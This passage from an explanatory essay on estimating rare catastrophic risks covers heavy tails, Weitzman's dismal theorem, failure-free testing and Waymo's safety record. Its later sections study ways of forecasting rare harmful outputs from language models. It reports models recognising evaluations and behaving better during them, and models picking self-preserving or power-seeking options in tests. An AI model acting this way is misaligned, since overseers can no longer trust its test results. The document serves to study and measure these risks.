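Prediction works best where engineers can repeat the test. Sornette reports that the European aerospace industry listens to carbon-fibre pressure tanks under increasing load, because the cracking sounds accelerate before a tank breaks. He also claims in *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) that his group gave advance warning of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of major falls in Chinese shares. These claimed successes are hard to judge without a count of false alarms. If crashes begin in 1 percent of months, and a signal precedes 90 percent of them but also appears in 5 percent of other months, about 85 percent of its warnings would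 be false alarms.

The concepts of black swans and dragon kings are partly compatible. Taleb defines a black swan by the observer's failure to expect it, so a dragon king is a black swan to anyone who isn't watching for it. The practical disagreement is about how many resources to devote to watching for such events.

For AI, researchers could compare the sizes of many incidents, measured for example by the number of agents involved. If there were more very large incidents than expected from the trend among smaller ones, that would suggest dragon kings, provided that the researchers chose their categories before looking at the data. They could also copy the rat experiment by running fleets of agents in isolation and gradually allowing more communication. If failures involving the whole fleet appeared only above a certain level of communication, operators would know to monitor that level. But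 if large failures had the same causes as small ones and no signal distinguished them in advance, the black-swan view would be more accurate.

The attack on Hugging Face looks more like a dragon king. The agents amplified each other's behaviour, and there were warning signs for two months, but nobody knows how many similar message boards did not lead to an attack. A distinct cause does not guarantee a useful warning. The CrowdStrike failure also had a distinct cause, but counting ordinary computer crashes would not have revealed it.

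### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Economists have debated a related problem in climate change. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that under certain assumptions, the expected harm from a catastrophe is infinite, even after people have learned from a lot of data. Economists call this result the dismal theorem.

Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's level, where consumption means what people have to live on after climate damage. Weitzman assumes that an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. As C approaches zero, that value rises without limit.

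He also assumes that people don't know the spread of y, called s, and must estimate it from n observations, starting from a prior proportional to s^(−k), which favours no particular scale. If they knew s, y could follow a normal distribution, which has a thin tail. Averaging over the possible values of s instead produces a Student-t distribution, whose tail is a power law with exponent n + k.

The expected value today of one guaranteed extra unit in the future is then

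E[M] = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

where β is a discount for time and f(y) is the probability density of y. The expectation diverges at this step. As y falls towards minus infinity, the value of an extra unit, e^(−ηy), grows exponentially, but f(y) shrinks only as a power of y. Their product eventually grows, so the integral is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough. Taken literally, society should give up almost everything today to guarantee one extra unit for the future.

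With η = 2 and n + k = 50, the product starts to grow only when y has fallen to about −25, where consumption is about 72 billion times smaller than today. A world economy of $100 trillion a year would have shrunk to about $1,400 a year for everyone on Earth combined. Everyone would have died long before that, so the infinity comes from consumption levels at which no society could exist.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects to the assumption that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. This assumption implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. If zero consumption is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, the expected loss is finite.

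Nordhaus also disputes the tail, arguing that scientists can put an upper limit on warming because they know about the climate from physics as well as from samples. In ice-core records covering 400,000 years, temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together, with about 12°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide. Nordhaus treats this figure as a safe upper limit because warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation overstates how much carbon dioxide warms the planet. Citing work by Costello and colleagues, he concludes that such a limit rules out the infinite result.

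Nordhaus then looked at past economic disasters in 188 countries. In a simplified version of the model, the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to c^k, and the expected value of an extra unit of consumption is infinite only if risk aversion, η, is at least k + 1. Most of his estimates of the tail exponent were around 4. He used k = 3 as an illustration, so η would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people's normal aversion to risk. However, some estimates for the very worst disasters were only about 2.3, and he warns that his overlapping data make such figures look more precise than they are.

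Learning over time can also keep extreme events from dominating expected harm, because a society that sees damage increasing can change what it is doing. Weitzman's model has only two periods, the present and a future about 200 years away, and he acknowledges that this plays down people's ability to learn and adapt gradually. He doubts that learning would help much with climate change, because warming continues long after the emissions that caused it.

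Weitzman keeps the expected loss finite by putting a very large but limited value on the survival of civilisation, and argues that the answer then depends mainly on that value. A limit on temperature would not solve this problem, because nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared far more about his basic ideas than about the technicalities, which seems the right way to read the theorem. Nordhaus's objections defeat the claim that the expected loss is infinite, but that loss can still depend mostly on guesses about the worst outcomes.

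### What carries over to AI

The argument about uncertain tails applies to AI even without infinite losses. Suppose an analyst is 99 percent sure that AI losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 3, and allows a 1 percent chance that α is 1.1. With a minimum loss of $1 million, the chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion is 1 in 200,000. This is 5,000 times higher than if α were certainly 3, so nearly all of the estimated risk of such a loss comes from the 1 percent chance that α is 1.1.

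More data would normally reduce this uncertainty, but there is no long, consistent record of losses from advanced AI. Weitzman could draw on 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and Nordhaus had 6,543 observations of economic change over ten-year periods. There is also no AI equivalent of the ice cores to bound estimates of how bad an accident could be. Any stated value of α for AI catastrophes is therefore a judgement. The lack of data does not justify assuming a thin tail or establish a heavy one.

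Nordhaus suggests a way to test whether the most extreme events matter for a decision. Suppose a city plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years and bans building within 100 metres of a fault. Planners can repeat the calculation for 1,000-year and 10,000-year earthquakes. If the safe distance barely changes, the far tail doesn't matter for this decision. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, the safe distance depends on the rarest earthquakes. An AI company deciding how many agents may share a network could likewise recalculate its limit with losses of up to $1 billion included, then $1 trillion, then more.

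Analysts should compare expected harm under different policies, because a huge expected loss does not show that a particular measure would reduce it. Nordhaus observes that if nothing can prevent the very worst asteroid strikes, they should not affect the choice between policies. Similarly, analysts should credit a limit on shared networks only for the catastrophes it would make less likely or less severe.

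### Estimating losses from written scenarios

Insurers already estimate losses from disasters that have never happened. For example, a US government terrorism insurance programme asked them to estimate losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar process for advanced AI, to counter what Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far.

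One team writes a detailed scenario, including the points at which somebody could have prevented the disaster. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur (λ) and the average loss if it did (ξ). The organisers add the result to the estimates for events that have already happened, publish the total and commission another scenario. Because the groups are separate, the underwriters can give a frightening but implausible story a rate close to zero.

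The mathematical model is a compound Poisson process, in which events arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

The expected yearly loss from a scenario is its expected number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. Suppose underwriters expect one AI-caused port closure every 500 years, costing $50 billion, and one grid collapse every 10,000 years, costing $1 trillion. Each adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss. If analysts who did not write scenarios had only a 30 percent chance of thinking of each, their estimate of the yearly loss would on average be $140 million too low.

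Carpenter and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but they measure the other analysts' error against the estimate from the scenario process, not against the true risk. If the underwriters' figures are far too high, analysts who ignored the scenarios could be closer to the truth. They also assume that errors in the underwriters' loss estimates average to zero, which nobody can check before a catastrophe happens.

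The version of the model that Carpenter and colleagues present also works least well for heavy tails, the kind that would make catastrophes most important. It requires a finite average loss, which rules out a Pareto distribution with α of 1 or less, and its variance formulas require α to be above 2. Its proofs also use a moment-generating function, a tool for calculating averages and variances, which is infinite for fat tails as Weitzman defines them. Carpenter and colleagues note that other researchers have extended such models to extreme losses.

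They also acknowledge that real events may trigger each other instead of arriving independently, and that writers may keep inventing variations on familiar disasters. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret because an AI that wanted to cause harm might choose something nobody had imagined. The total leaves out disasters that nobody thinks of, so it is not an estimate of all AI risk.

*Dark Speculation* contains no estimates of AI losses. In its main AI scenario, a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent and spreads it on New York subway trains carrying 5,000 people, but the paper gives neither a rate nor a cost for such an attack. It is hard to get a rate from such a story because every added detail makes the story less likely. Underwriters would have to estimate the rate for all similar attacks, and two groups might disagree about which attacks count as similar.

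The process could still help identify weak points and show which assumptions matter most. To test whether its numbers are usable, organisers could give the same scenarios to several independent groups of underwriters. If the groups' rates for one event ranged from once in 100 years to once in 10,000, their estimates of the expected loss would vary by a factor of 100 even if they agreed on the cost.

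## What failure-free testing can show

Estimates based on written scenarios depend heavily on judgement, so engineers prefer to test a system and count its failures. If the failures are rare catastrophes, the count will usually be zero. Statisticians can calculate how much safety a test record without failures demonstrates, and for catastrophes it is usually far too little.

### The rule of three

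Suppose a system has the same unknown probability of failure, p, in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians look for the value of p at which such a record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

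p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after 300 trials without a failure is 1 percent. If the true rate were higher, a test of this length would have produced a failure at least 95 percent of the time. The probability that the rate is below 1 percent also depends on what the testers knew beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95 percent.

The invented power grid takes a million actions a day, so the rule gives these testing times:

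| Event | Rate per action | Clean actions needed | Time on one grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious deviation | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 3 days |
| Spreading deviation | 10⁻¹⁰ | 30 billion | 82 years |
| Catastrophe | 10⁻¹² | 3 trillion | 8,200 years |

Even the three-day test is hard to pass. A grid with a deviation rate of exactly 1 in 1,000,000 would average three deviations in three days, so it would have only a 5 percent chance of having none. It would need a true rate of about 1 in 28 million to have a 90 percent chance of passing. If one deviation occurs, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the operators need about 4.7 days of testing instead of three.

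The operators could save a lot of time by testing each stage separately. They could observe 3 million ordinary actions for deviations, introduce 30,000 deviations to see whether any spread, and simulate 300 spreading deviations to see whether any became a catastrophe. If no test produced a failure, multiplying their bounds would give 10⁻¹². But this works only if the artificial deviations behave like real ones, including those during a heatwave.

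### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers faced this problem when computers began to control flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

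Finding and fixing bugs does not avoid the problem, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Butler and Finelli describe a program that failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on 0.08 percent after they had removed six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after they had removed 23, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

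Testing faster than real time can help. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. The gain is much smaller for a flight computer, which handles about ten inputs a second, and for the invented grid, which takes about 12 actions a second. A simulator that ran the grid at 1,000 times its normal speed would reduce 8,200 years of testing to about eight. But it would have to reproduce the rare conditions that cause catastrophes, and something would have to check three trillion results.

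Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They start with no knowledge of the failure rate and update after t₀ hours without a failure. The chance of another t hours without one is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 0.1 percent chance of running another million. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

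### What self-driving cars have shown

Kalra and Paddock applied the same statistics to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

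Real cars will have some fatal crashes, which makes their safety harder to demonstrate. If a fleet's true death rate were 20 percent lower than the human rate, it would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating an improvement. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet's rate of reported injuries was no higher than that of human drivers.

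Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas by the end of June 2026, almost as far as the 275 million miles. It calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The figures imply about 3 of these more serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 is subject to chance, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent.

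The evidence on injuries is strong, and independent researchers have partly confirmed it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, studied 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. The institute also found 4 percent more crashes of all kinds in Austin, so results varied by city. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that the institute's president warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

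Clubic notes, however, that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. *Data: Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a death in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another vehicle. The Waymo car may have done nothing wrong, but the human death rate includes crashes regardless of fault, so this death should count too. Even one death in 271 million miles would put the upper bound on Waymo's death rate at about 1.75 per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09, and any further deaths would raise it. Waymo's cars may well be much safer than human drivers, but the record of deaths alone cannot show it.

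### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge without claiming more than they know. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) applies it to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Suppose a company aims to build cars 100 times safer than human drivers and, before any road testing, is 90 percent confident that it has succeeded. The company doesn't specify how dangerous the cars might be if it has failed, so the method uses the assumptions that make confidence after testing as low as possible.

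If the test produces no deaths, the worst case is that the cars either only just meet the goal, with death rate ε, or are only just worse than human drivers, whose rate is p. The company's initial odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the safer possibility, and 95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Every mile without a death favours the safer possibility slightly, and after n miles the odds have grown by a factor of e^((p − ε)n). If θ is the initial confidence, the distance needed is

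n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

| Initial confidence in the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Under the formula, a company that starts out 95 percent sure needs no test, as the last row shows, so its argument is only as good as its reasons for being sure. Even high prior confidence can also leave an impractical amount of testing. If the grid's operators were 90 percent confident that catastrophes were 100 times rarer than the table's 10⁻¹² per action, they would still need about 2,070 years of clean operation to be 95 percent confident that the rate was no higher than 10⁻¹².

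Past success is one possible source of confidence in a new product. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has produced n safe products in n attempts, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance that the next product is unsafe is still about 8 percent. The calculation assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones and that the earlier ones are known to have been safe.

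Mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence for simple components. For example, engineers might prove that the grid's limiter never passes a command above a fixed level. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof can contain mistakes and applies to a formal description of a system rather than to the world. The proof about the limiter would not show that the level was safe when the lines were already overloaded. Zhao and colleagues note that nobody can yet prove that a machine-learning system's design is correct, so they place more hope in simple safety systems that work alongside such a system.

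### How much depends on independence

Duplicate safeguards may offer a way round the limits of testing, but the calculated risk can depend heavily on assuming that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that run once a second and vote on each answer. Each version fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the probability that two or more fail on the same run is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², and the chance of a wrong result in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the hourly chance could be as high as about 1 in 100, a million times higher.

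Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. They ran 27 such versions on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 percent of inputs, but the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are difficult, and each of two versions fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 in a million. Both actually fail on 1 in 10,000, even if neither team copied the other's mistakes. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still find clear evidence in *Modelling software design diversity* that using different versions improves reliability somewhat.

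A long test may not expose shared mistakes. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, but shared mistakes make two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would have a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took a test without joint failures as proof that the versions fail independently would estimate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

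The invented grid has the same weakness. If engineers introduced 300 deviations and neither the monitor nor the limiter missed any, they could claim a miss rate of at most 1 in 100 for each. To claim that both would miss the same deviation at most 1 time in 10,000, they would have to introduce 30,000 deviations without a joint miss, or assume that the two fail independently and rely on the first 300.

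### Why a clean test may not carry over to AI in use

The rule of three applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose 1 percent of the grid's 3 million clean actions took place in a heatwave. Those 30,000 actions support a bound of only 1 in 10,000 for heatwaves, so a week-long heatwave could produce as many as 700 deviations without contradicting the test. A difference between the inputs a system meets in testing and in use is called distribution shift. The problem is worse when an attacker is trying to make the system fail, because the attacker looks for inputs the testers missed.

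Waymo's record has similar gaps. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways and covers places with almost no snow. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handled construction sites. The comparison could not have revealed that problem, no matter how many miles the cars had driven on city streets.

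Updates are a separate difficulty because they change the system that the testers examined. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a bug fix can introduce a new and worse fault, and that the only direct way to rule this out is another long period of use. Strictly speaking, the count of clean trials returns to zero after each update. If the grid's operators replaced their AI model every four months, each model would take about 120 million actions. A perfect record would support a bound of 1 in 40 million per action, which is 25,000 times the assumed rate of catastrophes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant failure rate may still be a reasonable approximation if an unchanging safety system prevents most of the harm.

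An AI model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted, but a language model can develop such behaviour without anyone deliberately programming it. Several system cards (the reports on capabilities and safety that companies publish with new models) from 2025 and 2026, including Anthropic's for Claude Sonnet 4.5, describe models stating in their output during an evaluation that it looked like a test. Outside evaluators have reported the same thing.

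Models vary in how often they remark that they are being tested, as do tests in how often they prompt such remarks, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. A remark also does not show that the model would have behaved differently if it had not recognised the test. In some experiments, however, models misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test.

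If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 3 million clean trials that it recognised put no limit on its failure rate in use, and running more would not help. Testers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying records of real tasks, but they may not know whether the model still recognises them. Operators can also count failures in ordinary use. This is practical for the grid's daily deviations, but a catastrophe can't be counted until it has happened, so estimating its rate in advance requires methods that do more than count failures.

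## Estimating failures that testing has not seen

Counting failures records only whether each trial succeeded, but researchers can also learn from the trials in which a language model didn't fail. The model calculates a probability for every token it might write next, so researchers can sometimes work out how likely it was to write something harmful instead. They can also make a less safe copy of the model, in which failures are common, and calculate how much rarer the same failures are in the original. Since 2024, several groups have used these ideas to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary tests to measure.

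A failure can be rare because few inputs trigger it, or because a common input triggers it only when the model samples an unlikely sequence of tokens.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a model shows a particular unwanted behaviour in a single answer to that query. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts on average, the elicitation probability is 0.001. A tester who asks once will almost certainly record the request as safe, but someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

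Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much testing can miss when it takes only one answer to each request. They gave five open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the models' safety training. They first took one answer to each request, generated by always choosing the most likely token. Then they sampled 10,000 answers to each at a temperature of 1, and used another AI model to judge which were harmful.

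| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More attempts also changed which model looked safer. With small samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after about 1,000 attempts per request, it gave harmful answers to more.

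Some of the increase could come from mistakes by the judge. With 10,000 attempts at each request, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests, even if every answer were harmless. The results for Olmo suggest that this is not the main explanation. The judge flagged nothing for 82 percent of Olmo's requests, so if it made false alarms equally often with every model, they could account for at most 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B.

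Rates this low matter because so many people use these systems. If a model answers a million queries a day, an average elicitation probability of about one in a million, the deviation rate in the invented grid, would still produce about one harmful answer a day.

### Forecasting the worst query

A company might test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to people who send millions. Even if the new queries are of the same kind, the most dangerous of them will probably be more dangerous than any in the test. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic, try to forecast how much more dangerous they will be.

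They need to measure very small elicitation probabilities without much computation, so in most of their experiments they calculate the chance that the model will write one particular harmful sentence. This is the product of the probabilities of the sentence's tokens. If a sentence has 12 tokens and the model gives each a 1 in 10 chance, the probability of the sentence is 10⁻¹². Calculating this takes one run of the model over the sentence, whereas a tester who sampled answers would need a trillion of them, on average, to see the sentence once.

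They then convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, from about −3.3 when p is 10⁻¹² to −2.6 when p is 10⁻⁶ and 0.4 when p is one half. It has no upper limit as p approaches 1, so extending a trend in the scores can never produce a probability above 100 percent.

The forecast uses only the ten highest scores in the test. For each one, the researchers note S(ψ), the proportion of test queries that score at least as high. They plot the logarithm of S against the score and fit a straight line:

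ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The worst of n queries should score roughly as high as the level that one query in n exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n and solving for the score gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

and converting back gives the forecast probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)). The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima described earlier. If the highest scores behave like the Gumbel family, the proportion of queries above a given score shrinks exponentially as the score rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line.

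Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the level that one query in 100 exceeds is 10⁻¹². The score has then risen by 0.69 for a tenfold increase in queries. Extending the line gives these forecasts:

| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 6 |

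Ordinary testing at the first level would almost certainly find no failures, yet the forecast is that a million queries would include one that gets a harmful answer about 18 percent of the time. This forecast depends heavily on the slope, and ten points aren't enough to estimate the slope very precisely. If the score rose a third more slowly with each tenfold increase, the forecast would be 3 percent instead of 18, and if it rose a third faster, 42 percent.

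### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They had a model write 100,000 queries on each topic, made forecasts from a small part of them, and checked the forecasts against the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

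The method was less accurate over all the combinations of test size, number of queries and model taken together. 72 percent of forecasts of the worst query were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The other 28 percent must therefore have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Testing with 1,000 queries instead of 100 reduced the average error from a factor of about 100 to a factor of about 20.

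For comparison, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which assumes that the logarithms of the elicitation probabilities follow a log-normal distribution. This baseline's average error was a factor of about 250, and it underestimated the worst query 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight-line method. How often a method underestimates matters more for safety than its average error, because a forecast that is too low could lead a company to release a model it should have held back. The baseline does badly because typical queries determine the shape of its curve, and they are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

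A company might care less about the worst query than about the chance of at least one harmful answer. If the n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, this chance is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The total risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous, as with deviations on the invented grid. Forecasts of this risk from 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with more than 300 for the baseline.

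Using one fixed sentence is the weakest part of these experiments, because a model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled between 100 and 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a key term. Forecasts of the worst query were wrong by a factor of only about 1.5. Sometimes a later query got harmful answers more than half the time although no test query had, and the forecasts predicted 75 percent of these cases. However, the largest forecast in this experiment was for 10,000 queries, and an answer can contain a key term without being useful to anyone.

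The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions under up to 100,000 different sets of background instructions. The forecasts again beat the baseline on individual questions, but the two methods did about equally well on averages over groups of ten questions. The researchers acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may not reflect what it would do in a more open-ended situation.

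A more practical test used the forecasts to decide how to spend a fixed budget for finding dangerous queries: generate many with a cheap model or fewer with an expensive one. The forecasts identified the better option 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 percent of the time. This accuracy is useful for planning tests but far from a reliable safety guarantee.

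None of the forecasts went further than three orders of magnitude beyond the test. The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of queries, which would require extrapolating at least three more orders of magnitude. In the experiment on planning tests, the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further ahead they went. Overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it, but nobody has checked whether this pattern continues over longer ranges. The test queries and later queries also came from the same source, so the experiments do not show what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model.

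### Importance sampling

Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute but is too narrow, while sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot. Importance sampling is a compromise in which researchers sample from a different process that makes the event common, then reweight the results to correct for the difference.

Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives the answer x, and let q(x) be the probability that a less safe model, called the proposal model, gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 if not. The chance that the original model gives a harmful answer is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves this unchanged:

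Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is the average of [p(x)/q(x)]h(x) over answers from the proposal model. Researchers can therefore draw k answers from that model and estimate the probability as

(1/k) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] h(xᵢ)

The weight of an answer is the ratio p/q, so an answer that the proposal model gives 1,000 times as often as the original has a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal model can give every harmful answer that the original can.

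Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the proposal model gives it half the time. The answer has a 95 percent chance of never appearing in 500 samples from the original, but it will appear about 250 times in 500 samples from the proposal model, each time with a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is then 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. An estimate made this way will typically be within 5 percent of the true rate. Sampling the original would take about 5 million answers to be as accurate.

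Real savings are much smaller, because a model can give many different harmful answers and the proposal model may give some of them too rarely. Suppose half of the original model's risk comes from an answer the proposal model gives half the time, and the other half from an answer it gives 1 time in 10,000. In 95 percent of experiments with 500 samples, the second answer never appears, and the estimate is half of what it should be. In most of the rest, it appears once, with a weight of 0.5, and the estimate is about ten times too high, so the estimates are correct only when averaged over many experiments.

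Angell and colleagues therefore try to keep the proposal model close to the original. They adjust the original model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, then blend the result with the original. They try several strengths of adjustment and several blends on a tenth of the requests, and keep the combination that should give the steadiest estimates.

Sampling from this proposal model took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to get similar estimates. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for inventing facts and agreeing too readily with the user, two faults that appear in answers to harmless questions, although it was tested on only 20 questions for each. It reduced the number of samples most where the fault was rarest.

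Angell and colleagues checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples per request. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear about once in such a sample, and a much rarer one would usually not appear. They also excluded requests that produced no harmful answers in those samples. One of their estimates is as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², a rate at which ordinary sampling would need about 200 billion answers to produce one example. The accuracy of estimates far below 1 in 10,000 therefore depends on whether the proposal model found all the important ways the original model can fail, which nobody has verified.

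### Small changes in wording

Estimates that need less computation made it possible to study how the wording of a request affects the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another AI model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning the same. The rewrites often changed that probability by several orders of magnitude, even though they were not attempts to trick the model. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19 percent for the rewrite most likely to produce a harmful answer.

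Part of this could be chance, because the highest of 25 uncertain estimates is likely to be too high, but ordinary sampling confirmed that much of the effect was real. For each of 100 requests, the researchers sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the worst rewrite. The proportion of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11 percent with the original wording to 61 percent with the rewrite for Llama-3.1-8B, from 17 to 64 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 5 to 31 percent for Phi-4.

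A precise estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the risk in real use, because users will word the same request in many ways. If 24 of 25 wordings each had a 1 in a million probability of causing a failure and the other had a 19 percent probability, the average would be about 1 in 130, nearly all of it from that one wording. A tester who tried five of the 25 at random would have an 80 percent chance of missing it.

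Estimates for many wordings are more useful. The researchers used 30 percent of the rewrites to predict how likely the other 70 percent were to include one above a given level of danger. If F(τ) is the proportion of tested queries with a probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The predictions matched the results well. But the researchers appear to have divided the individual rewrites at random, which would put rewrites of almost every request in both groups. Predicting the risk from new requests would be harder. The formula also cannot predict anything worse than the worst tested query, which is why Jones and colleagues extend a fitted line instead. A natural next step would be to combine the two methods, using importance sampling to estimate the elicitation probabilities and the fitted line to extend them to more queries.

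### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Importance sampling uses a less safe model to find failures but must weight each one correctly. Logit Path Extrapolation, which Pernice and Aranguri proposed in 2026, avoids this weighting. It creates a series of models between a less safe version and the original, measures how often they comply with a harmful request, and extends the trend to the original.

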